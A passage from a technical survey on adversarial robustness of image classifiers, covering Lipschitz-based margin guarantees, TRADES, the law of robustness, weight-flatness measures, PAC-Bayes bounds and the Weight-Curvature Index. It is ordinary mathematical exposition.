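The decision boundary is in the same place in both columns, but with the larger weights the Lipschitz constant is ten times as high and the other three measures are lower. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change when the logits do, so a classifier can have a small KL divergence, gradient and curvature on its training images just by being confident about them. This may partly explain why networks with small input gradients tended to have larger gaps in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

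### Margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

Take a correctly classified image $x$, and let $h_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ be the true class's lead over a rival class $j$. Suppose that, within a distance $r$ of $x$, no lead differs from its value at $x$ by more than $L$ times the distance. For any perturbation of size at most $r$,

$$h_j(x+\delta) \;\ge\; h_j(x) - L\|\delta\| \;\ge\; m - L\|\delta\|,$$

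where $m$ is the logit margin. The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\| < m/L$. So no attack smaller than $m/L$ can change the label, as long as $m/L$ is no larger than $r$.

Suppose a network has a logit margin of 2 on a CIFAR-10 image and $L = 40$ for changes of up to 0.05 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then no attack smaller than $2/40 = 0.05$ can change the label, so the label is safe from attacks within the usual budget of $8/255 \approx 0.031$. If $L$ were 100, the guarantee would cover only attacks smaller than 0.02. An attack with the usual budget might then succeed, but it might not, because $L$ describes the steepest change and the margin may shrink more slowly in most directions.

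Dividing by $L$ also corrects the logit margin for scale, since multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 10. For the linear classifier above, $m/L$ equals the input margin of 0.27. If $L$ limits each logit separately instead of the difference between two logits, the guaranteed distance is only $m/(2L)$, because the true class's logit can fall while a rival's rises.

*Does Order Matter* notes that a tight Lipschitz constant $L$ is difficult to compute for deep networks, so much of the research relies on bounds and approximations. An estimate from PGD can't provide the guarantee, because PGD can underestimate $L$, which makes the guaranteed distance too long. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) avoids the problem by using networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design, meaning that the output never changes by more than the input does. Such a network's certified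 robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly with a wide enough margin. Unlike accuracy under PGD, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The guarantee applies to each image separately. Wide margins and a small $L$ around the training images keep robust training error low, but each test image has its own margin and $L$. To bound the gap between robust training and test error, we also need to explain why margins and $L$ should be similar on new images.

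### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES by splitting robust error in two. An image counts towards robust error either because the classifier gets the benign image wrong, or because it gets the benign image right but the decision boundary is within the attacker's reach. Therefore

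$$E_{\text{rob}} = E_{\text{nat}} + E_{\text{bdy}},$$

where natural error $E_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of benign images that the classifier gets wrong, and boundary error $E_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary.

After adversarial training, boundary error makes up most of a typical network's robust error. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) show a CIFAR-10 network with benign test accuracy above 80% and robust test accuracy of nearly 50%. Its natural error is therefore below 20%, and its boundary error is at least 30%.

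Smoothness comes in because neither error has a useful gradient, so a trainer needs a substitute. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign is the prediction. Zhang and colleagues minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss such as the logistic loss, scaled so that $\phi(0) = 1$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. If an attack flips the prediction, the product $f(x)f(x+\delta)$ is negative and the second part is at least 1. Its average is therefore never below the boundary error. With more than two classes, TRADES uses the KL divergence in its place.

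The penalty compares the network's outputs on the benign and attacked images without using the true label. As *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, it therefore pulls the two outputs together even when the classifier gets the benign image wrong, which makes the wrong answer more stable. MART was a response to this problem.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which smoothness and accuracy conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attack can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error and a natural error of 50%, so its robust error is also 50%.

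The split doesn't explain the robust generalization gap. Subtracting the training errors from the test errors gives

$$g = \big(E_{\text{nat}}^{\text{test}} - E_{\text{nat}}^{\text{train}}\big) + \big(E_{\text{bdy}}^{\text{test}} - E_{\text{bdy}}^{\text{train}}\big),$$

and a penalty on training images acts directly only on the training terms. Zhang and colleagues study errors on the whole distribution and leave the analysis of finite training sets to future research.

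### Do smooth and accurate classifiers exist?

In the stripes example, the conflict arises because the two classes touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes touch in real image datasets. (A different group introduced boundary thickness.) For every image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The table shows the smallest distances they found.

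| Dataset | A test and a training image | Two training images | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the attack budget, so no attack can turn two images from different classes into the same image. SVHN and Restricted ImageNet meet this condition only after a few duplicate or very noisy training images are removed.

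Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes permit a classifier that is smooth, accurate and robust. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest possible image of class } i}{r},$$

and predict the class with the smallest value. Moving an image by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most the same amount, so each $f_i$ is Lipschitz with constant $1/r$. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. An attack smaller than $r$ raises $f_y$ by less than 1 and lowers the others by less than 1, so the prediction stays correct. If the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images held for all possible images, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

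But nobody knows the full set of possible images of a class. Suppose a trainer builds the same classifier from the training images alone, so that $f_i$ depends on the distance to the nearest training image of class $i$. The functions still have a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, and no attack smaller than $r$ succeeds on a training image. However, a new image may be closer to a training image of the wrong class than to any of its own class, and so be misclassified. This classifier can therefore have a large gap, while the one built from all possible images has none, even though both have the same Lipschitz constant and zero robust training error.

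Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. In their experiments, AT and TRADES produced some of the smoothest and most robust networks, but both had large generalization gaps. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and that current training methods either fail to make networks smooth enough or fail to generalize.

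A robust classifier could also exist but be too large to build. Li and Li prove that, for some distributions with well-separated classes, the number of parameters a network needs to bring its robust test error close to zero grows exponentially with the input dimension. This is a worst-case result, and real images may be easier. Yang and colleagues report proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of their datasets.

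### Smoothness around the training images only

Memorizing the training images robustly takes far fewer parameters. Li and Li start with an ordinary classifier that is accurate on benign images but easy to attack. They then modify it to give each training image's label everywhere within that image's attack budget, and leave its answers unchanged elsewhere. The new classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and accurate on benign test images, but still easy to attack on test images. If the ordinary classifier is a network of moderate size, the modification adds only about $ND$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, for $N$ training images with $D$ input values each.

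Their experiments suggest that adversarial training produces something similar. They measured the largest gradient of the loss within various distances of the training images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss was flat within the budget used in training but very steep outside it. As CIFAR-10 training went on, the loss within the budget became smoother by this measure around training images but less smooth around test images.

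Li and Li also prove this in a simplified case. Each input has one patch containing a signal that reveals the class, and its other patches contain random noise. The attack can change only the signal patch. A two-layer network first learns part of the signal, then memorizes the noise in each training example. The memorized noise protects the training examples because the attack can't alter it, but it doesn't protect new examples, which have different noise. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set but only 17.5% on the test set, although its benign test accuracy was 98.5%.

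### A bound based on the input gradient

Li and Li also state an upper bound on the gap in robust loss that depends on smoothness. For the usual threat model, it is

$$L_{\text{test}} \;\le\; L_{\text{train}} + C\,N^{-\frac{1}{D+2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\nabla_x L(x+\xi,\,y)\big\|_1\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ and $L_{\text{train}}$ are robust losses and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The expectation is the average, over new images, of the steepest input gradient that an attacker could reach. Li and Li call it "global flatness", but it concerns changes to the input, not to the weights, and a higher value means a steeper loss.

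As with Chu's guarantee, the dimension is in the exponent, so more data hardly tightens this bound. With CIFAR-10's $N = 50{,}000$ and $D = 3{,}072$, the factor $N^{-1/(D+2)}$ is 0.9965.

A more serious limitation is that the proof appears to reach this rate only if the attack budget shrinks as the training set grows. The proof estimates the density of the data by spreading each training image over a region the size of the budget, and the sampling error grows like $N^{-1/2}\varepsilon^{-D/2}$. Keeping this error small enough requires a budget of about $N^{-1/(D+2)}$. For CIFAR-10, that is again 0.9965 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would let an attacker replace almost any image with any other. At the usual budget of 8/255, the error term is above $10^{2000}$.

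One step of the proof shows that an attack with any budget $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss on an image by at most $\varepsilon$ times the steepest gradient within reach. In the linear example, the steepest gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.13, so the limit is 0.113, compared with an actual rise of 0.103. Li and Li also give a lower bound on the average rise, proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the average gradient norm at benign images. They present this as a lower bound on the robust generalization gap, but it bounds the difference between robust and benign loss on new data. That difference is a lower bound on the gap only when the robust training loss is no higher than the benign test loss. A network that has fitted its attacked training images closely can meet this condition.

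The gradient in the upper bound is an average over new images, so nobody can compute it from the training set alone. In Li and Li's CIFAR-10 experiment, this average grew much faster than the average over training images, and the generalization gap grew with it. Both rose as training went on, so the experiment doesn't show that the gradient could rank separately trained networks by their generalization gaps.

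### The law of robustness

In a different line of theory, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke showed that a network needs many more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than to fit them at all. Under this result, called the law of robustness, a network trained on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each needs far more than $nd$ parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant bounded. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million.

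The argument runs roughly as follows. The law assumes a kind of high-dimensional distribution, such as a Gaussian, on which any smooth function is nearly constant for most inputs. If the inputs have a length of about 1, the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by a fixed amount is around $e^{-d/L^2}$, ignoring constants. To fit random noise in the labels, the function must do this on a sizeable share of the $n$ examples, which has a probability of around $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains only about $e^p$ functions that differ meaningfully from one another. One of them is likely to fit the noise only if $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, so

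$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The law concerns the training set. Bubeck and Sellke left open how it connects to robust generalization, and *Does Order Matter* takes up that question.

### When a smoother network has a larger gap

*Does Order Matter* considers squared loss, $(f(x)-y)^2$, with labels and outputs between −1 and 1. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$. The labels contain noise with an average variance of $\sigma^2$, which no function of the input can predict. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ and a benign training loss of $\hat R_0$, its gap in robust loss is at least

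$$\sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\Big)^2.$$

The proof bounds the two losses separately. On a training example, an attack can change the output by at most $L\rho$, so the robust training loss is at most the squared term. On new data, the loss is at least $\sigma^2$, with or without an attack. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives the lower bound on the gap.

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, which is the noise from randomly flipping about one label in 15 when the labels are −1 and +1. Let the benign training loss be 0.01, far below the noise level, and let $\rho = 0.03$. With $L = 5$, the gap is at least $0.25 - (0.1 + 0.15)^2 \approx 0.19$. Making the network smoother, with $L = 2$, raises this lower bound to $0.25 - (0.1 + 0.06)^2 \approx 0.22$.

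This happens because the comparison keeps the benign training loss fixed. Both networks have fitted the noise, but the smoother one's loss rises less when an attacker perturbs the training images. Its robust training loss is therefore lower, while the noise in new labels is as unpredictable as before, so the gap is larger here even though test performance is no worse. A lower bound also doesn't determine the actual gap, so the network with $L = 2$ need not have the larger one.

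The result depends on the label noise. Without noise, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the lower bound can't be positive, so it gives no information about the gap. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires this noiseless case, because separated classes leave no doubt about an image's label, so the two results don't contradict each other. In the noisy example above, the bound also becomes uninformative once $L$ exceeds about 13, where the robust training loss could be as high as the noise.

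*Does Order Matter* then uses the gap to show that the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$, the same rate that earlier work found without considering attacks. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.0035, so this rate barely limits how smooth an image classifier can be. The lower bound on the gap doesn't depend on dimension in this way, but it applies to squared loss. Most experiments instead train networks on cross-entropy, and researchers usually measure the gap in robust error.

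## How is flatness measured for the robust loss, and why should a flat minimum help?

Flatness measures assess how much the robust loss rises when a trained network's weights change slightly. At a flat minimum it barely rises, and at a sharp one it rises steeply. Stutz and colleagues give the usual reason for preferring a flat minimum. The weights that minimize the loss on training images differ slightly from those that minimize it on new images, as though the loss surface had shifted. A small shift hardly changes the loss if the minimum is flat, but leaves the network with a higher loss on new images if it is sharp.

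This picture doesn't specify how far or in which direction the surfaces are shifted, and the measures below make different assumptions about this. For all of them, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

### Changing the weights, then attacking again

Let $R(w)$ be the robust loss of a network with weights $w$, averaged over a set of images, and let $\nu$ be a change to the weights. Stutz and colleagues limit the change separately in each layer $l$, in proportion to the size of that layer's weights:

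$$B_\xi(w) = \big\{\nu : \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 \text{ for every layer } l\big\}.$$

With $\xi = 0.5$, the change to a layer can be half as long as the layer's own weight vector. Average-case flatness is the mean rise in robust loss over random changes from this set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[R(w+\nu)\big] - R(w),$$

and Stutz and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Draw a random change for each layer and add it to the weights.
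2. Run 20 steps of PGD against the changed network and record the loss.
3. Repeat this for ten random changes and average the losses.
4. Subtract the robust loss of the original network.

Step 2 needs a new attack because the old adversarial examples were the worst that PGD could find for the old weights. They may be weaker against the changed network, and reusing them would then make the minimum look flatter than it is. Step 4 removes the height of the loss surface so that a network with a high but constant loss doesn't count as sharp.

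Worst-case flatness replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\max_{\nu \in B_\xi(w)} R(w+\nu) - R(w).$$

Here each of 20 PGD steps updates the weight perturbation and the image perturbations together. Every image in a batch of 128 has its own perturbation, but they all share one weight perturbation. Stutz and colleagues run the search ten times per batch and keep the worst result. Because each batch gets its own worst-case weight perturbation, the exact value of this measure can't be lower than it would be with a single one for all the images.

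The loss rises so quickly in the worst directions that Stutz and colleagues had to use a far smaller $\xi$ to compare models on worst-case flatness, 0.00075 instead of the 0.5 used for average-case flatness. Their AT network scored 1.21 for average-case flatness and 6.48 for worst-case flatness, but the two scores come from neighbourhoods of very different sizes. The worst-case score also varies between training runs, and was 5.1 when they trained the same network again.

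Kim and colleagues adopted average-case flatness with $\xi = 0.5$ and ten random changes, but they used PGD10 and computed it on the training set instead of mainly on test images.

### Sharpness, curvature and tolerance to noise

Estimated sharpness is the largest rise in cross-entropy when the weight vector moves by at most a fixed distance $\rho$. Kim and colleagues use $\rho = 0.1$ and approximate the maximum with a single step along the gradient. They compute it separately on benign images and PGD10 examples, and the formula does not recompute the attack after the weights move. Their scale-adjusted version measures each weight's change relative to that weight's size, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1.

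Two other measures come from the Hessian $H$, here the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the input. Its largest eigenvalue, $h_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, changing the weights by $\nu$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\nu^\top H\nu$. A worst-case change of length $\rho$ therefore raises it by about $\tfrac12\rho^2 h_{\max}$. Independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight raises it by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ on average, because the cross terms average to zero. So for small weight changes, the largest eigenvalue corresponds to worst-case flatness and the trace to average-case flatness.

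The last measure, which Kim and colleagues call `pacbayes_flat`, uses error instead of loss. It is $1/\sigma'$, where $\sigma'$ is the largest amount of Gaussian noise that can be added to a network's weights before its average error rises by 0.1, or ten percentage points. A flatter minimum tolerates more noise, so it has a larger $\sigma'$ and a smaller $1/\sigma'$. The appendix of Kim and colleagues' paper states the opposite, that a higher value implies a flatter minimum, and following it would reverse the interpretation of this measure's correlations.

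A network that already misclassifies more than 90% of PGD10 examples can't lose another ten points of accuracy, however much noise is added to its weights. It therefore never reaches the ten-point threshold and counts as extremely flat by this measure, although it has almost no robustness.

### Why the flatness of the benign loss is a different quantity

The robust loss is never lower than the benign loss, but a change to the weights can raise the robust loss in a direction where the benign loss is perfectly flat. Suppose a linear classifier correctly labels an image of class $+1$ in which 1,000 values are zero, and the weights on those values are also zero. Lowering each of these weights to −0.01 doesn't change the benign margin, because each new weight is multiplied by zero. But an attacker who raises each of the 1,000 values by $8/255$ now lowers the margin by $1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times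 0.031 \approx 0.31$.

In large networks, weight changes in many directions affect the response to perturbations more than the response to the image itself. This fits Stutz and colleagues' finding that average-case flatness correlated with robust test loss at only 0.27 when measured on the benign loss, but at 0.85 when measured on the robust loss.

### The same network with different curvature

A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so for any $a > 0$,

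$$\frac{w_2}{a}\,\max(0,\; a\,w_1 x) = w_2 \max(0,\; w_1 x).$$

Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number $a$ and dividing the next by $a$ does not change the function the network computes. Its margins, response to attacks and generalization gap therefore stay the same, but rescaling changes how far the weights must move to reach a higher loss. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this fact in 2017 to show that rescaling can make a minimum look almost as sharp as one likes.

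Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and receives an input of $x = 1.1$ with true class $+1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The attacker lowers the input to 1, so the robust loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w_1 w_2})$. The table compares weights of $(1, 1)$ with $(10, 0.1)$, which is the same network rescaled by $a = 10$. All the measures use the robust loss or robust error, with a new attack after each change to the weights.

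| Measure | $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ | $(w_1, w_2) = (10, 0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.27 | 19.7 |
| Hessian trace | 0.39 | 19.7 |
| Estimated sharpness, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.039 | 0.38 |
| $1/\sigma'$ | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| Scale-adjusted sharpness, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Worst-case flatness, $\xi = 0.1$ | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Average-case flatness, $\xi = 0.1$ | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

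The second network is much sharper by the first four measures. Reducing $w_2$ by 0.1 removes a tenth of it in the first network but all of it in the second, where the output becomes zero. The last three measures limit changes relative to the size of the weights. A 10% change to $w_2$ is 0.1 in the first network and 0.01 in the second, and it has the same effect on the output of both.

Stutz and colleagues showed the same problem in a real network, a ResNet-18 in which batch normalization follows each convolutional layer. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, which cancels any factor applied to the layer's weights. When they multiplied the weights and biases of all these layers by 2 or by 0.5, robust test error under AutoAttack stayed the same. But the largest eigenvalue, computed for the benign loss, fell from 1,990 to 505 after doubling and rose to 7,936 after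 halving. Both values are close to what theory predicts. If the weights are twice as large, a change to them must also be twice as large to have the same effect, so the curvature should fall by a factor of four, to about 498. Halving the weights should raise it by the same factor, to 7,960.

Worst-case flatness was 6.48, 6.49 and 6.50 for the three versions. Average-case flatness was 1.21, 1.27 and 1.36, a spread that Stutz and colleagues attribute to the random draws. A difference of 0.1 in average-case flatness between two networks may therefore be only sampling noise.

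Relative limits per layer don't remove every rescaling problem. Multiplying a single ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the function, but it increases the total size of the layer containing the incoming weights. The limit then permits larger changes to the other units in that layer, even though their weights haven't grown, so the minimum looks sharper. Kim and colleagues' scale-adjusted sharpness avoids this problem by limiting the change to each weight separately.

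### Confidence still changes the result

Multiplying only the last layer by 10 makes a network more confident without changing its predictions, and relative limits don't correct for that. The linear classifier from the earlier sections, with $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, shows the effect on worst-case flatness. With $\xi = 0.1$, the robust loss rises as follows, first when the true class is $+1$ and the classifier is right, then when the true class is $-1$ and it is wrong.

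| Example | $w = (2,-1)$ | $w = (20,-10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Misclassified | 0.10 | 1.36 |

Higher confidence makes the minimum look flatter on examples that the classifier gets right under attack and far sharper on those it gets wrong. An overfitted network gets far more attacked examples wrong on the test set than on the training set, so its minimum can look flat on the training set and sharp on the test set. Confident mistakes also raise the robust test loss, so confidence may explain some of the correlation between that loss and flatness measured on test images.

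### The PAC-Bayes argument

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the picture of shifted valleys with a proof. It bounds the loss of a network with noisy weights, and Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, state it for the robust loss. The proof begins with two probability distributions over weights. The prior $P$ must be fixed before anyone sees the training data, and here it is Gaussian noise around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The posterior $Q$ is the same noise around the trained weights $w$. The KL divergence between them is the average over $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. For noisy weights $w+u$, that logarithm is

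$$\frac{\|w+u\|^2 - \|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\|w\|^2 + 2\,w\cdot u}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The noise $u$ averages to zero, so the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. It is small if the weights are small compared with the noise.

A standard inequality relates averages under the two distributions. For any function $h$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^h\big].$$

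Now let $h$ be $\lambda$ times the difference between the robust loss on new data and on the training set, where $\lambda$ is a positive number chosen in advance. For weights that don't depend on the training set, the training loss is an average over $n$ independent examples and rarely strays far from the loss on new data. If each example's loss is between 0 and $B$, the mean of $e^h$ over possible training sets is at most $e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}$. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so this limit also applies to the average over $P$, and Markov's inequality turns it into a statement about the training set at hand. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

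$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[R_{\text{new}}(w+u)\big] \le R_{\text{train}}(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_u\big[R_{\text{train}}(w+u)\big] - R_{\text{train}}(w)}_{\text{rise under noise}} + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda B^2}{8n} + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\lambda}.$$

The theorem applies under attack without changes, because an example's robust loss is still a single number between 0 and $B$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it needs a version of the theorem with extra conditions on how often very large losses occur.

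Increasing the noise level $\sigma$ makes $\|w\|^2/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$ smaller but raises the training loss of the noisy network. At a flat minimum, $\sigma$ can be large before the loss rises much, so the guarantee is stronger. Because the first term depends on the ratio $\|w\|^2/\sigma^2$, flatness matters only relative to the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a network with batch normalization lets it withstand twice as much noise but leaves this ratio unchanged.

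The guarantee is too weak to be informative for networks of realistic size. Suppose a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, can take noise half as long as its weight vector without any rise in robust error. With $m$ weights, the noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$, so $\sigma^2 = 0.25\,\|w\|^2/m$, and the KL divergence is $2m$, or 22 million. Even with the best choice of $\lambda$, the terms after the training error add up to at least $\sqrt{22{,}000{,}000/(2 \times 50{,}000)} \approx 15$. To bring this penalty below 1, the highest possible error, the noise would have to be more than seven times as long as the weight vector. The argument is a reason to expect flatter minima to generalize better, but it can't be used to predict the size of the generalization gap.

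Also, the bound applies to the noisy network, but people use the trained one. *S2O* restates a result by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues that uses margins to extend the bound to the trained network. If the noise moves no logit by more than $\gamma/4$, it changes the difference between any two logits by at most $\gamma/2$. Any example that the trained network gets wrong then has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network, so a bound on how often such margins occur also bounds the trained network's error rate. Farzan Farnia and colleagues extended this result to networks under attack. One of their bounds assumes smooth activation functions and an attacker who takes a single gradient step within a Euclidean budget, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks or PGD with the usual threat model.

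### The Weight-Curvature Index

The noise level is a free choice, so it makes sense to look for the one that gives the tightest bound. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) had already used a second-order approximation to bring the trace of the Hessian into a PAC-Bayes bound for adversarial training. Xu and Zhang go on to choose the noise separately for each layer. Let $W_k$ be the weights of layer $k$, $\sigma_k$ the noise in that layer and $H_k$ the Hessian of the robust training loss with respect to that layer's weights. The second-order rise in loss is $\tfrac12\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$. Xu and Zhang use $\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$, which is twice as large but affects only a constant in the result. Each layer then contributes

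$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2} + \sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$$

to the bound, where $\|W_k\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_k^2$ to zero gives

$$\sigma_k^2 = \frac{\|W_k\|_F}{\sqrt{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}},$$

so a layer with large weights gets more noise and a sharply curved layer gets less. At this noise level the two terms are equal, and their sum is

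$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

Dropping the constant and adding up the layers gives the Weight-Curvature Index:

$$\mathrm{WCI} = \sum_k \sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}.$$

A lower index means a tighter bound, other things being equal. Because the index multiplies curvature by weight size, a sharp minimum with small weights can have an index as low as that of a flat minimum with large weights.

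Rescaling the layers also leaves the index unchanged. Multiplying a layer by $a$ and dividing the next by $a$ multiplies $\|W_k\|_F^2$ by $a^2$ in the first layer and divides the trace by $a^2$, with the reverse in the next layer. For the two-weight network above, the index is 0.89 with weights of either $(1,1)$ or $(10, 0.1)$. This invariance depends on treating the layers separately. To study the weights and traces individually, Xu and Zhang also use a simpler upper limit on the index, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, multiplied by the square root of the sum of all the traces. For the same network, that limit is 0.89 with weights of $(1,1)$ and 44 with weights of $(10, 0.1)$.

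Xu and Zhang's bound also includes a term they call the perturbation discrepancy, which the index omits. Such a term is necessary because a Hessian computed at fixed adversarial examples describes how the loss changes if the attack stays the same. An attacker would choose new perturbations for the noisy weights, and these are at least as harmful as the old ones. Ignoring the difference makes the noisy network look more robust than it is. Stutz and colleagues avoid this error by attacking again after each change to the weights.

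Another problem is that the best $\sigma_k$ depends on the training data, while the prior has to be fixed beforehand. Trying a limited set of noise levels chosen in advance solves this and adds only a small term to the bound. The second-order approximation is a bigger assumption, because a deep network's loss needn't be close to quadratic over the distances that the noise covers. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that their assumptions may not always hold in practice, and they cite experiments in which the index moved with the gap during training. They also note that the Hessian traces require heavy computation.

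A later revision of the paper centres on a different bound. It models the spread of weights that stochastic gradient descent produces by training on small random batches, rather than choosing the noise. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of that spread, the rise in loss is $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, which is large when the weights vary most in the directions where the loss is most curved. Xu and Zhang use this term to explain robust overfitting. Cutting the learning rate makes the updates smaller and narrows the spread in the sharp directions, so the term falls and robust accuracy jumps. As training continues, the curvature keeps growing until it outweighs the narrower spread, so the term rises again and robust test accuracy declines.

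The explanation fits the timing that Rice and colleagues observed. However, narrowing the spread also raises the KL divergence, which contains $-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma$, so the bound as a whole may not improve when one of its terms falls.

### Flat minima that generalize badly

The rescaling argument shows that some measures of flatness are arbitrary, but it leaves open whether a minimum that is flat by any reasonable standard must generalize. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that it need not, even when the loss on every example is a smooth convex function of the weights. They call a minimum $\rho$-flat if the loss is zero everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of it, which is a much stricter condition than a small Hessian or a slow rise in loss. They construct a problem in which some flat minimum of the training loss has a high loss on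 new data, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the training set grows. A sharp minimum of the same training loss generalizes optimally.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,024 features, each with a weight $w_i$, and a fair coin toss decides whether each feature is on or off in each example. The loss on an example is the sum of $\max(0, w_i - \rho)^2$ over the features that are on. With ten training examples, a given feature is off in all of them with probability $1/1{,}024$, so the chance that at least one feature is never on is about 63%. Suppose there is such a feature, and that its weight is $\rho + 1$ while all the other weights are zero. The training loss is then zero, and it stays zero if the weights move by up to $\rho$ in any direction. But the feature is on in half of all new examples and adds 1 to the loss each time, so the expected loss on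 new data is 0.5.

A second minimum has weight exactly $\rho$ on a feature that does appear in training and zero on all the others. It isn't flat, because any increase in that weight raises the training loss, but its loss on new data is zero. The first minimum is flat partly because the training examples contain no information about one of its weights, which is also why it fails on new data.

This doesn't contradict the PAC-Bayes bound. In the example, the number of features has to double with each extra training point to keep the 63% chance. Noise in $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so being flat within a distance $\rho$ only guarantees that the network tolerates noise of about $\sigma = \rho/\sqrt{d}$. The penalty $\|w\|^2/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$ therefore grows in proportion to $d$, and the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

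An optimizer might never find such a minimum, so Schliserman and colleagues also study gradient descent on the worst training loss within a radius $r$ of the current weights. They prove that with suitable settings this method converges quickly to a flat minimum, but that its loss on new data can be as high as a constant times $\eta^2(r-\rho)^2T$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ the number of steps. With a normal step size, this bound stops shrinking once $r$ exceeds $\rho$ by about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 steps. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally in the same setting. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which takes less computation because it approximates the worst case with one gradient step, can even end in a sharp minimum, and it can generalize as badly as descent on the worst-case loss.

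These are worst-case constructions with convex losses and no attacker, so they don't show how often flat minima fail in adversarially trained networks, whose losses are not convex. In 2023, Wen and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks, which are closer to real networks, and measured flatness by the Hessian trace. In some of their settings the flattest minima failed to generalize, while in others SAM still found solutions that did. A small gap therefore requires some condition on the network or the data in addition to a flat minimum of the training loss.

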